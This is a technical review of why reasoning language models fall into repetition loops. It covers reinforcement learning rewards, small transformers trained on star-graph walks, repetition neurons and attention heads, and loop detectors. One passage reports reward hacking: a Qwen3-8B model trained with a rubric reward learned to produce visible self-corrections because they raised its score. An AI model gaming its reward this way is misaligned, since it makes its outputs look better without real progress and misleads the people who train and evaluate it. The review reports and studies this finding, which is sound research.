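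### Adding only reinforcement learning

Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because a base model and the finished reasoning model differ by several stages of training. The Phi-4 models are an exception, because Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by giving Phi-4-reasoning a small amount of reinforcement learning. The loop rate on the AIME barely changed, from 43% to 45%. That difference means very little with 60 problems and greedy decoding, where repeated attempts at the same problem are often identical. On LoopBench, statement loops became slightly rarer at all three temperatures (from 13.4% to 12.0% at temperature 0.6, for example).

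However, according to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Microsoft rewarded correct answers but also penalized repeated sequences of five tokens and excessive length. The comparison therefore shows that this reward did not make loops much more common, but it doesn't show what a reward for correct answers alone would have done. It is a little surprising that the repetition penalty had so little effect. The training may have been too brief, or the model may have looped too rarely during training for the penalty to matter.

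*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-8B, starting from its non-thinking mode. Both use a reward that depends partly on a checklist for each problem. A language model judges which items a response satisfies, and some items give credit for optional extras, such as checking a result by another method. The existing method, Rubrics as Rewards, gives the whole response one combined score. The paper's new method scores each reasoning step separately, and each score affects only the tokens in that step.

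They then measured self-correction on the 2025 AIME:

| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Responses that loop | Self-correction phrases per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| One score per response | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Separate scores for each step | 26.5% | 14.8 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the 48.1% to reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to produce visible corrections because they raised its score. The rise from 0.9 to 25.4 self-correction phrases supports this. But the model looped more often before the training, when it hardly corrected itself, so the reward cannot have created the tendency to loop. The reward appears to have changed what the model writes while it loops. Under the reward explanation, both self-interruption and looping should have grown during reinforcement learning, but here only self-interruption did.

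However, Qwen had already trained the starting model's same weights to reason in thinking mode, so it was not a base model. Xie and colleagues also define looping more broadly than the other two studies, including returns to earlier steps without converging on an answer. Their rates may therefore include a lot of semantic repetition that never became an exact loop. A reward for checking also differs from an outcome reward, which merely doesn't penalize checking.

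Pipis and colleagues argue that learning errors can cause loops in reinforcement learning too, even without a separate teacher. Sampling several attempts and reinforcing the correct ones is roughly like training the model to imitate a better version of itself that gets *k* tries at each problem and keeps the best. The analogy is reasonable, but it suggests a smaller effect than in distillation. The model generates every attempt itself, so it never learns from text far beyond what it can already write, whereas a distilled student with 1.5 billion parameters has to imitate reasoning it may be unable to follow. The analogy also leaves out the failed attempts, whose probability GRPO reduces, including any that looped until they ran out of tokens.

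## Small transformers that loop in a controlled task

Released reasoning models have gone through several kinds of training, and nobody knows what probability a perfectly trained model would give to each next step. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial task in which they set those probabilities themselves. They could then compare a trained model with a perfect one and see which errors lead to loops.

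### Finding a path through a star

A star graph has a central node, the root, and several separate paths leading away from it, each ending in a leaf. Pipis and colleagues add a start node with a single arrow to the root and choose one leaf at random as the goal. The graph they use most, G(5,5), has five paths, and each leaf is four steps from the root. The model receives a list of all the arrows, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write a walk from one to the other, node by node. The nodes are labeled with numbers that are shuffled in every example, so the model has to work out the route from the list instead of memorizing it.

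At each node, a walk in the training data moves one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Reaching the goal takes five forward steps in a row, which happens on 17% of attempts (0.7^5), so the average example contains about five restarts.

These restarts make the task resemble reasoning. The random walk corresponds to a trace in which the model tries something, drops it and begins again, while a direct path would correspond to the step-by-step answers of earlier language models. A forward step is a "progress-making action", and a jump to an already visited node is a "cyclic action", like restating a fact. In a real trace, an action would be a short stretch of text that carries out one logical step.

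Almost every step in the task is easy. To restart, the model copies the name of the start node. Each node along a path has only one outgoing arrow, so the model can look up the current node in the list and copy the next one. But five arrows leave the start node, and to pick the right one the model has to trace the path backward from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed in 2024 that transformers trained on direct paths learn the later steps early but fail to learn this first one, even though the networks are large enough to represent the solution. They give all the arrows at the start node about the same probability.

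### A hard step next to an easy one

Proposition 3.1 of the paper describes what such a model learns. Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of context, and each calls for a different hard action. In every context, the training data contain the correct hard action with probability 1 − *p* and an easy action, which is the same in all contexts, with probability *p*. A learner that cannot distinguish the contexts fits the data best by assigning probability *p* to the easy action and (1 − *p*)/*n* to each hard action.

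To prove this, let *q*₀ be the learner's probability for the easy action and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ its probabilities for the *n* hard ones. Its average loss is −*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*)(log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ). Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is smallest when each one is proportional to its weight in this formula. The weights are *p* for the easy action and (1 − *p*)/*n* for each hard one. They already sum to 1, so the best probabilities are equal to the weights.

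At the root of G(5,5), *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 5. The teacher (here, the random process that generates the walks) moves forward with probability 0.7, so a perfect student would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. A student that cannot tell the arrows apart gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 it gives to restarting. If its choice depends only on the current node, greedy decoding will send it from the start to the root and back forever. The student has learned the right probability for restarting, but it loops because the probability of moving forward is split five ways. Restarting is the most likely choice whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which requires at least three arrows when *p* is 0.3 and at least ten when *p* is 0.1.

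A transformer can also use the earlier part of the walk, so Pipis and colleagues trained one to see whether it would loop too. It had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, and it learned from 2 million walks by next-token prediction alone. The first versions of the paper reported results from models mistakenly trained without masking padding, the filler tokens that bring sequences to the same length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models and corrected the results. The retrained models still loop, but some conclusions changed.

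At low temperature, the transformer goes back and forth between the start and the root, as predicted. At temperature 0.2, it returned from the root to the start an average of 6.16 times per walk. A student with fixed probabilities of 0.3 for restarting and 0.14 for each of the five arrows would restart on 90% of its visits to the root at this temperature, and so return about nine times. The transformer returns fewer times, probably because its probability of restarting tends to fall with repeated visits. When it leaves, it picks an arrow more or less at random, and it reached the goal in 19.83% of walks, about the rate expected from guessing among five arrows.

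In this version, the training walks never enter a wrong path, so the model has no examples of recovering from one. Pipis and colleagues therefore also trained a model on walks that explore. At the root, these walks take the correct arrow with probability 0.5, take one of the wrong arrows with total probability 0.2, and restart with probability 0.3. A walk that reaches a wrong leaf goes back to the start. A model trained on these walks can find the goal by trial and error and is much more accurate at higher temperatures than under greedy decoding.

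But its walks remain too long. At temperature 1, they averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Before the correction, the figures were 108.1 and 24.4, so the walks have shrunk from about 4.4 times the ideal length to 2.7 times. The extra length comes mostly from wrong turns. It need not come from restarting too often, because at temperature 1 a student that has learned the right restart probability restarts at the root as often as the teacher. Under the task's rules, a student that guessed among the five arrows would need almost 90 steps on average with no limit on walk length. Raising the temperature thus stops the student from avoiding the hard choice but doesn't teach it which arrow is right.

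Making the choice at the root easier reduces the loops. On G(5,3), where each leaf is only two steps from the root, the 12-layer model reached the goal almost every time and looped only briefly. Even on this graph, a two-layer model looped more than the 12-layer one, and a one-layer model looped far more than either. Limited capacity can therefore cause loops, just as training that fails to find the solution can. This matches the size trend among released models from the same family.

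### Errors that recur

Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In another experiment on G(5,5), the teacher chooses one of the five arrows at random, follows that path to its leaf, and starts again if the leaf is not the goal. A perfect student would give each arrow a probability of 0.2 and need five attempts on average.

The trained model came very close to this. On its first visit to the root, it gave the path it would later enter most often an average probability of 0.209. But greedy decoding always takes the most probable arrow, however small the margin, and the same arrow tended to be the most probable on every visit. Pipis and colleagues found that the model entered its most-visited path an average of 11.84 times per greedy walk. It found the goal in 44.4% of walks. Always staying on one path would have succeeded about 20% of the time, and trying two paths about 40%, so the model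 evidently tried only two or three of the five before getting stuck.

Self-reinforcement is one possible explanation: the model repeats an arrow because its earlier choice is in the context. To test this, Pipis and colleagues also checked the second most probable arrow, which greedy decoding does not take. In the version before the correction, the first choice stayed the same between consecutive visits in 98.7% of cases and the second choice in 72.8%. If the errors were independent from visit to visit, the first choice would agree only 20% of the time. The persistence of the second choice suggests that the model can keep favoring an arrow without having taken it. The list of arrows doesn't change during a walk, so anything in it that tilts the model slightly toward one path on the first visit is probably still there on later visits.

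The correction matters most for a variant meant to prevent these loops. After the walk has visited a path, the teacher lowers that path's probability by a fixed margin and shares the difference among the untried paths. With a margin of 0.1, a path visited once drops to 0.1 and the other four rise to 0.225. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would then never take the same path twice under greedy decoding. Before the correction, the trained model still looped noticeably, and Pipis and colleagues took this as a sign that the tendency was robust even when the training data discouraged it. After retraining, the model with a margin of 0.1 does not loop under greedy decoding. Such small errors seem fairly easy to train away, at least here, where the margin creates a difference in probability more than ten times as large as the model's original bias.

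Small errors are also easy to remove with temperature. Suppose one arrow has a probability of 0.21 and the other four share the rest equally. At temperature 0.2, its probability is still only about 25%, whereas a student facing a hard choice at the root would restart 90% of the time. In the retrained models with only small errors, walk lengths at high temperature closely match the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable fix for small errors and a stopgap for large ones.

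They also combined the two sources of error in a graph with ten paths. The teacher takes the correct path half the time and four of the nine wrong paths with probability 0.125 each. Under greedy decoding, a perfect student would go straight to the goal, but the trained model took its most-visited path 16.89 times on average and succeeded in only 15.0% of walks, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1.

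Pipis and colleagues explain this by what the model can learn from a failed attempt. At first, it cannot distinguish the ten paths. After it takes a wrong path and comes back, it can identify that path, because the path appears earlier in the walk. In the training data, a path already visited comes up again with probability 0.125. The model still cannot identify the correct path among the other nine, so they share the remaining 0.875 equally, at about 0.097 each. The known wrong path is therefore more probable than any single alternative, and greedy decoding returns to it. They proposed this explanation but did not measure it separately, though the model's first choice stayed the same between visits 94.58% of the time.

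### How a loop becomes harder to leave

In the two OpenThinker3 traces, the highest next-token probability rises toward 1 once the final loop has begun. The small transformers did not show this rise at first. With exploration, the model's probability of restarting stayed near 0.3 no matter how many times it had already restarted.

Pipis and colleagues then changed one training example in a thousand, about 2,000 of the 2 million, into a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the root. With this change, the probability of restarting rose toward 1 as a loop continued. For the model trained without exploration, the average number of returns at temperature 0.2 rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

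A perfect learner would do much the same. In an ordinary walk, a trip from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while in a looping walk it is certain. Each completed trip therefore multiplies the odds that the model is in a looping walk by nearly five. If those odds start at one in a thousand, the correct probability of restarting at the root is 30% on the first visit, 32% after two trips, 60% after four and 96% after six. The model is right to infer this from the data, even though doing so makes it much worse at the task.

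Only about one in 2,400 ordinary walks from the teacher begins with five such trips in a row, so a model that had learned the teacher's probabilities and sampled from them would seldom reach the point where the loop takes over. Under greedy decoding, a student with a learning error reaches that point every time. The error starts the loop, and the rare looping examples then make it nearly permanent.

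Pipis and colleagues suggest that a language model might learn the same inference during pretraining, from a few documents in which some text repeats many times. A few of the human-written passages that Holtzman and colleagues examined did end in a repeated phrase, although a phrase that appears three times is much weaker evidence of an endless loop than these artificial walks. The rising confidence also resembles the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured with pasted sentences. A reasoning model could therefore have inherited what keeps its loops going, even if later training causes them to start.

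The effect depends on a loop starting first. When Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the experiment with equally good arrows, they needed 1% of them instead of 0.1%. The average probability of the most visited path then rose from 0.209 on the first visit to the root to 0.797 on the tenth. The walks that reached a tenth visit had started at 0.210, so selecting unusual walks does not explain the rise. But at temperature 0.2, the added examples increased looping only slightly, because random choices usually broke the repetition before the model's confidence could build. Looping walks also had little effect on the model trained with a margin of 0.1, which had no greedy loops for them to reinforce.

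### The two OpenThinker3 traces

Pipis and colleagues compare these mechanisms with the traces about letter pairs and about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. They had the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue the cut traces at temperature 1 as well as 0.7, which shows how much additional randomness helps. The table gives the number of continuations, out of 50, that GPT-5 judged to have made progress:

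| Where they cut the trace | Student, temperature 0.7 / 1 | Teacher, temperature 0.7 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 1 / 8 | 34 / 32 |
| Eight-digit numbers, first contradiction | 19 / 21 | 50 / 48 |
| Eight-digit numbers, final loop | 10 / 27 | 34 / 42 |

The letter-pairs trace is the closest match to a hard step next to an easy one. To move forward, the student has to produce an insight about the problem's structure, such as that the last word can contain G only if no two of the letters H to L form a pair. It can restate that each word is in alphabetical order just by copying. Even at temperature 1, the student produced such an insight only a quarter as often as its teacher. Randomness made it less likely to repeat itself but rarely produced the insight it needed, much as the small transformer left the root at higher temperatures without having learned which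 arrow to take.

The first loop in the other trace, where the student keeps leaving out the last digit, looks more like a recurring error. When the student continued from the first contradiction under greedy decoding, it repeated the loop two or three more times before identifying the mistake, and later got stuck. But its errors here are not small, since it escaped far less often than QwQ-32B and raising the temperature to 1 made almost no difference. Pipis and colleagues therefore compare this loop to their ten-path experiment, in which the teacher strongly favours the correct path but the student returns to a familiar wrong one.

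They classify the final loop as another case of avoiding a hard step. This is less convincing, because the next step was easy and even QwQ-32B got stuck there under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 helped the student far more here than at the other two cuts, increasing the number of successful continuations from 10 to 27. That would be expected if the loop persisted mainly because the preceding text was so repetitive.

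### From the small models to large ones

The small transformers looped even though they were trained without web text or rewards, so neither is necessary for looping. Next-token prediction on traces with frequent restarts is enough if the model fails to learn some of the steps. This rules out the strongest forms of the other two explanations, that loops can come only from a pretrained prior or only from reinforcement learning. Pretraining and reinforcement learning could still contribute to loops in released models, where all these factors are present.

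The task also leaves out some failures seen in real traces. A walk ends when it reaches the goal, so the model cannot keep checking an answer it has already found, and the experiments cannot explain that kind of overthinking. Each action is a single token, so the model can only repeat an action verbatim. In real traces, Duan and colleagues found that models consistently return to the same ideas in different words before they start repeating text exactly, as the student did with the letter pairs.

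The single-token actions may also make loops more likely than they would be in language. Pipis and colleagues argue that the proposition applies to stretches of text too, because a model trained to predict tokens also learns the probability of longer sequences. But greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, not the most probable sequence. If five possible next steps each have a probability of 0.14 and all begin with "So the pair", then "So" has a probability of at least 0.7, and the model will start one of them instead of restating a fact. Splitting the probability five ways leads to a restatement only if the five steps start with different tokens, or if the restatement can start the same way they do and then continue with a more probable token where they diverge.

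The evidence that large models loop for these reasons is still limited. It comes from one student with 1.5 billion parameters, on two problems, at three cuts that Pipis and colleagues chose because the student was stuck there. At these cuts, the student gives less probability to moving forward than its teacher does. But the proposition implies something more specific, that the student gives about the same probability as the teacher to restating a fact and spreads the rest over many possible next steps. Pipis and colleagues did not measure this, because the same step can be worded in many ways and the wordings are difficult to group reliably.

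Their proposed remedy would be another way to test the explanation. They suggest adding brief hints to a teacher's trace at the points where the student's loss is high, so that the next step is easier to learn. If students trained on these traces looped less even though the traces still contained all their restatements, that would be good evidence that the hard steps had been starting the loops.

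## What happens inside a model when it loops

Cutting a trace and letting a model continue it can show that the model tends to restate a fact, but not which parts of the network cause this. Some researchers look for those parts directly. If the components that make a base model repeat itself also keep a reasoning model in its loops, that would be evidence that the loops are inherited from the base model.

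A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Both parts add their results to the token's hidden state, a long list of numbers. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state.

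### Induction heads and repetition neurons

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that copies from earlier text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat", a second "The cat" leads these heads to promote "sat on the mat".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism using the sequence ABCAB. A head in an earlier layer records in each token's hidden state which token came before it, so the state of C records that B preceded it. At the second B, the induction head looks for a token that followed B earlier, finds C, and makes C more likely to come next. This describes small models well, but larger ones are more complicated. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*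 (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports that when Bansal and colleagues removed heads one after another, copying ability fell almost linearly, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Wang and colleagues that a model repeats itself when its induction heads, which copy earlier text, dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. The existence of induction heads can't explain loops by itself, because models copy names and technical terms all the time without getting stuck.

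In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied the feed-forward networks of four pretrained models, including Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They generated 1,000 repetitive texts with each model and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activation kept rising as the repetition continued. Most of these "repetition neurons" were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle group detects the pattern and the last layer drives the copying.

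They then set these neurons to zero from the point where a text began to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and had more effect than switching off random neurons. Making the repetition neurons more active increased repetition. In one text, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then repeated sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying in general rather than particular words.

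However, switching these neurons off left most of the repetition in place, and activating random neurons also made many texts repetitive. Almost any disturbance may make a model repeat itself. The experiment also switched the neurons off only after the text had begun to repeat, so it is better evidence about why loops continue than about why they start.

Even in a single base model, different heads can sustain the same loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had them continue with greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. For each loop they kept, they wrote a second prompt containing the repeated passage twice, which made the model produce the same loop by copying. They then estimated how strongly each head favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely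 token that would break it.

In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, two attention heads supported both natural and copied loops, though they began contributing later in the natural ones. A third head supported only natural loops, and a fourth only copied ones. In both cases the repeated tokens became more probable, and the text was identical. Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution without removing the head, so the exact contributions are uncertain. Still, their results suggest that similar loops don't necessarily share a mechanism.

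### Editing neurons in models that think

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited similar components in Gemma 4, a family of Google models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. These models loop on long factual lists. When asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then filled the other 41 places with "Volans". The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five out of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking on, and never with thinking off.

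The researchers estimated how much each neuron's activity raised the probability of the next token in a loop. They then zeroed, reversed or amplified the most promising neurons and generated complete responses to see whether the model still looped. In a fourth model, which divides its feed-forward work among many subnetworks, they disabled three of the subnetworks. On prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 of 384 responses to 12. The prompts that caused these loops were all rewordings of prompts they had used to choose the edits, so it is unclear how far the edits generalize.

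In E4B and in the 31-billion-parameter model with thinking on, the edits did better than all five random edits of the same size, so some components in these models matter more for loops than others. But the ranking of neurons changed greatly between loops. Even across repeated runs of the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in the 31-billion-parameter model. Reversing a single neuron removed all 13 of E2B's loops on the selection prompts, but on new prompts it only reduced the number of loops from six to four. Lazaridis and colleagues do not claim to have found a general loop circuit.

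Their most useful evidence about cause came from letting the models write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. In the two larger models, the edits reduced exact repetition, but many responses became endless self-correction. One response kept returning to the title of an episode and included the words "I am looping" without settling on an answer, because the edits couldn't supply a fact the model lacked. When the researchers tried to disable self-correction in one of these models, late loops disappeared, but prompts that had worked before began to fail. The "wait" spiral and the exact loop therefore seem to depend at least partly on different components. Nobody made the same edits in Gemma 4's base models, so the experiment doesn't show when either set of components developed.

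### The stages of a statement loop

Duan and colleagues followed the transition from a spiral to an exact loop in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. To find semantic repetition, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence, sorted the averages into 200 clusters, and tracked which cluster each new sentence fell into. The sentences were moving among the same few clusters before the text repeated word for word.

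These clusters may reflect tone as much as ideas. One contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem. Let me check again." A model could return to this cluster every time it starts a new and useful approach. Returning to it shows that the model is expressing the same kind of doubt again, but a reader still has to check whether the reasoning has progressed.

Words like "but" and "wait" also became more frequent. They often appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that many continuations are plausible. In 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples, these words were most common, and received the largest share of attention, just before exact repetition began. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B used them more in looping traces than in other traces, and more than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did.

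Duan and colleagues conclude that this excess attention drives the model into the loop. But each additional "wait" gives the heads another "wait" to attend to, so the word's share of attention would probably rise even if the attention did nothing to cause the loop. To test whether the attention contributes to the loop, they would have to reduce attention to these words while leaving them in the text.

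Once exact repetition begins, the entropy of the model's predictions falls almost to zero. The researchers also compared the hidden states at the same word, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive rounds of the loop. After several rounds, the cosine similarity between these vectors was almost 1, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction, and the distance between them was almost 0. Both effects would probably occur however the loop began.

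They attribute the continuing loop to where the model directs its attention. Attention plotted by position forms a V, with most of it going to the first few tokens and the latest 128. The first tokens act as an "attention sink", which means they receive a lot of attention almost regardless of their content. The same pattern occurs in normal generation, where it does no harm. But in a loop the latest tokens are all copies, so the model has little else to draw on and predicts another copy.

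Numerical loops can reach this state without a spiral. For example, when a calculation produces a long run of zeros, the zeros fill the recent text. This fits the finding that base models have numerical loops about as often as reasoning models do.

### Predicting a loop from hidden states

Duan and colleagues used these changes to build an early warning for statement loops. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish hidden states inside loops from normal ones. It gives each sentence a score *x*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the sentence's average hidden state, using learned weights, plus a constant. The classifier was 99.8% accurate in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but recognizing a loop that is already under way is easy.

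To catch loops earlier, they added up the scores with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). After sentence *i*, the running total is

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *r*),

where *r* is the average score in traces that don't loop. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, usually three to five. Suppose *r* is −3 and the threshold is 10. A single strange sentence with a score of 2 adds 5 to the total, which then drains away over the next few sentences if they score below −3. But a run of sentences that each score −1 adds 2 every time and crosses the threshold at the sixth, although the classifier would not call any of them a loop.

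In tests on eight models with greedy decoding, the method detected 64% to 76% of loops before exact repetition began and gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of traces that never looped. Successful warnings came, on average, 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the loop. When the total no longer had to stay high for several sentences, detection rose to 72% to 86%, but false alarms rose to 40% to 62%.

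The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces, which makes the method look more practical than it is. For Qwen3-8B, the method detected 64% of loops and gave false alarms on 30% of normal traces. If 10% of traces loop, 1,000 traces would produce 64 correct warnings and 270 false ones, so about one warning in five would be correct.

Many traces show the supposed warning signs but never loop. These false alarms suggest that a spiral makes a loop more likely but not inevitable. What happens at the end of the spiral still needs explaining.

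Even an established loop is often easy to interrupt. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after a sentence had repeated three times. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then ended its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases, and in 88% when they intervened at the early warning instead. They did not report whether the answers were correct, but the result shows that a seemingly inescapable loop can depend on the text staying the same.

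### Word Salad Chopper and the claim of self-awareness

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, trained a similar classifier to cut repetition out of reasoning traces. They split each trace at its paragraph breaks and used a separate language model to compare the meaning of the pieces. A piece counted as "word salad" if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.99. Over 55% of the tokens that three models distilled from R1 generated on GPQA under greedy decoding were word salad by this measure.

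Under greedy decoding, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B seldom recovered after producing several repetitive "word-salad" pieces in a row. On GPQA, 96% of later pieces were also repeats. At temperature 0.6, the share was 43% on GPQA and 14% on the 2025 AIME. Xie and colleagues say models are unlikely to leave such a loop on their own, but their figures support this mainly for greedy decoding.

The classifier was trained on the hidden states at every paragraph break in 1,000 traces from each model. Everything after the start of sustained repetition was labelled word salad, including later paragraphs that did not repeat anything. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier was about 90% to 94% accurate under greedy decoding, but accuracy fell to 78% on the AIME at temperature 0.6. Only about 11% of the pieces in that setting were repeats by the similarity measure. A classifier that never flagged anything might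 therefore have scored about 89%, unless the labelling rule made word salad much more common in the test.

During generation, the system cuts the trace when the classifier flags two pieces in a row. It then adds a prompt to finish the answer and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to do so. With greedy decoding, this shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's GPQA responses from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At temperature 0.6, the responses were 14% shorter and accuracy didn't change, while responses to grade-school problems were only 3% shorter. The added prompt was necessary, because cutting the trace without it reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 90.8% to 83.2%.

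Xie and colleagues also tried three penalties on tokens that have already appeared. A repetition penalty scales down a token's score, a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, and a frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence. They give these accuracies for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.6:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
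| Repetition penalty | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Presence penalty | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Frequency penalty | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

The frequency penalty lowered accuracy the most, probably because mathematics, like the code in Unsloth's test, has to reuse symbols often. Xie and colleagues reject all three penalties as too unpredictable. This seems too harsh on the presence penalty, which lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on two tests and raised it on the other two. But they report only accuracies, so it is unclear how much any of the penalties reduced repetition.

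They call the models "self-aware" because the classifier can detect from the hidden states when a model is stuck. This is reasonable in a narrow sense, since the hidden states do contain information about the repetition, but they also contain information about most other features of the preceding text. The classifier could be responding to repeated words, frequent expressions of doubt, or the length of the trace so far. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows how easily this can happen with a related method. Between 45% and 90% of supposed reasoning features became active when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning.

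Self-awareness in a stronger sense would require the model to use the information, for example by stopping or by reliably reporting that it is stuck. A model that loops until it runs out of tokens shows no sign of doing so, and Gemma's "I am looping" did not end its spiral. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the signal that the classifier detects and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to stop. They could also train the classifier on a base model. It would probably work there too, since the neurons Hiraoka and Inui identified already respond to repetition in pretrained models. The classifier's success would then be little evidence of anything specific to reasoning models.

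### Testing for a shared origin

Once a statement loop has begun, it looks very much like repetition in a base model, because in both the repeated text becomes more probable with each round and makes up nearly all of the recent context. However, the predictions of Pipis and colleagues' small transformers also became more confident as the models looped, and these models were trained on a few looping walks and no ordinary text. Such networks may therefore respond to repetition in similar ways whether they learned to do so in pretraining or later.

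Reasoning training has more to do with the start of a statement loop, since instruct models rarely write the doubts and fresh starts that precede it. But the ability to doubt and start over may come from the base model. Hu and colleagues describe evidence from Venhoff and colleagues that base models already have the basic reasoning abilities and that reasoning training teaches a model when to use them. Later training could then cause problems by making the model use its inherited ability to backtrack too often.

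Comparing attention patterns cannot settle whether loops are inherited from the base model or made by training, because two models could both attend mostly to recent tokens but use different components to do it. Mahaut and Franzon found that different attention heads produced identical loops in one base model. Hu and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which imitation training and distillation produced a group of new reasoning heads.

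A better test would first find the components that keep a base model's loops going. Researchers would then switch off the same components in the reasoning model made from it, both during the "wait" spiral and after exact repetition had begun. They would need to compare the effect with that of switching off random components and check that the model could still copy names and numbers correctly. If the loops stopped but the spirals continued, the reasoning model would have inherited the mechanism that sustains loops, though not necessarily the cause of their onset.

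*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers a way to run the test in the other direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers built one dictionary for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and all its later versions from reinforcement learning. They then took the features that training had strengthened, added them to the original model and removed them from the final one, to see which affected the models' mathematics. To study loops, researchers could add such features to a base model as it continues a half-finished reasoning trace. If it then began to spiral, those features would be a likely cause of the onset.

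In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team released feature dictionaries for seven models, six of them base models, and used repetition features to make a model produce repetitive attempts. A base model's dictionary can fit its later versions imperfectly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that one of these base-model dictionaries captured only about half of the variation in the corresponding instruct model's hidden states, although changing selected features still flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases. Features that cause repetition when researchers turn them up also may not be the ones that cause natural loops, since turning up even random neurons made Hiraoka and Inui's models repeat themselves. It would be more informative to turn down the base model's repetition features in a reasoning model that is about to loop.

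## How rewards can lengthen reasoning

The claim that reinforcement learning rewards long reasoning can mean three things. The developer may have added a length bonus, which gives longer responses higher scores. The loss, the formula that turns scores into updates, may contain a length bias, which makes training favour longer responses even when they score no better. Or the reward may depend only on the final answer, regardless of the response's length. A bonus or a bias pushes length up by itself, but a reward based only on the final answer does not.

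Developers sometimes use length bonuses. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) cites a method by Ye and colleagues that shapes the reward to encourage longer outputs. A reward can also favor length by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model that answers questions about sound earned credit for its reasoning steps as well as its answers. Without a length penalty, its responses kept getting longer, eventually very sharply, probably because more text gave it more chances to earn credit.

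### What DeepSeek rewarded

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's scores for accuracy and format counted equally. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 and a wrong one 0, however long the response was. R1's reward for staying in the target language was based on the proportion of words in that language, so it didn't depend on length either. For general requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek trained reward models to score the responses. To keep the helpfulness model from scoring answers higher just for being long, it trained the model on pairs of similar length and showed it only the final summary, not the reasoning trace. The published recipe therefore had an outcome reward that didn't depend on length, and no length bonus.

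It is less clear whether DeepSeek-R1's training contained a length bias. Most descriptions of GRPO, including those that cite DeepSeek's original 2024 paper on the method, divide each response's contribution by its number of tokens. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no such division and compares the probability of each whole response under the new and old versions of the model. DeepSeek may have simplified the notation, or its code may also have left out the division.

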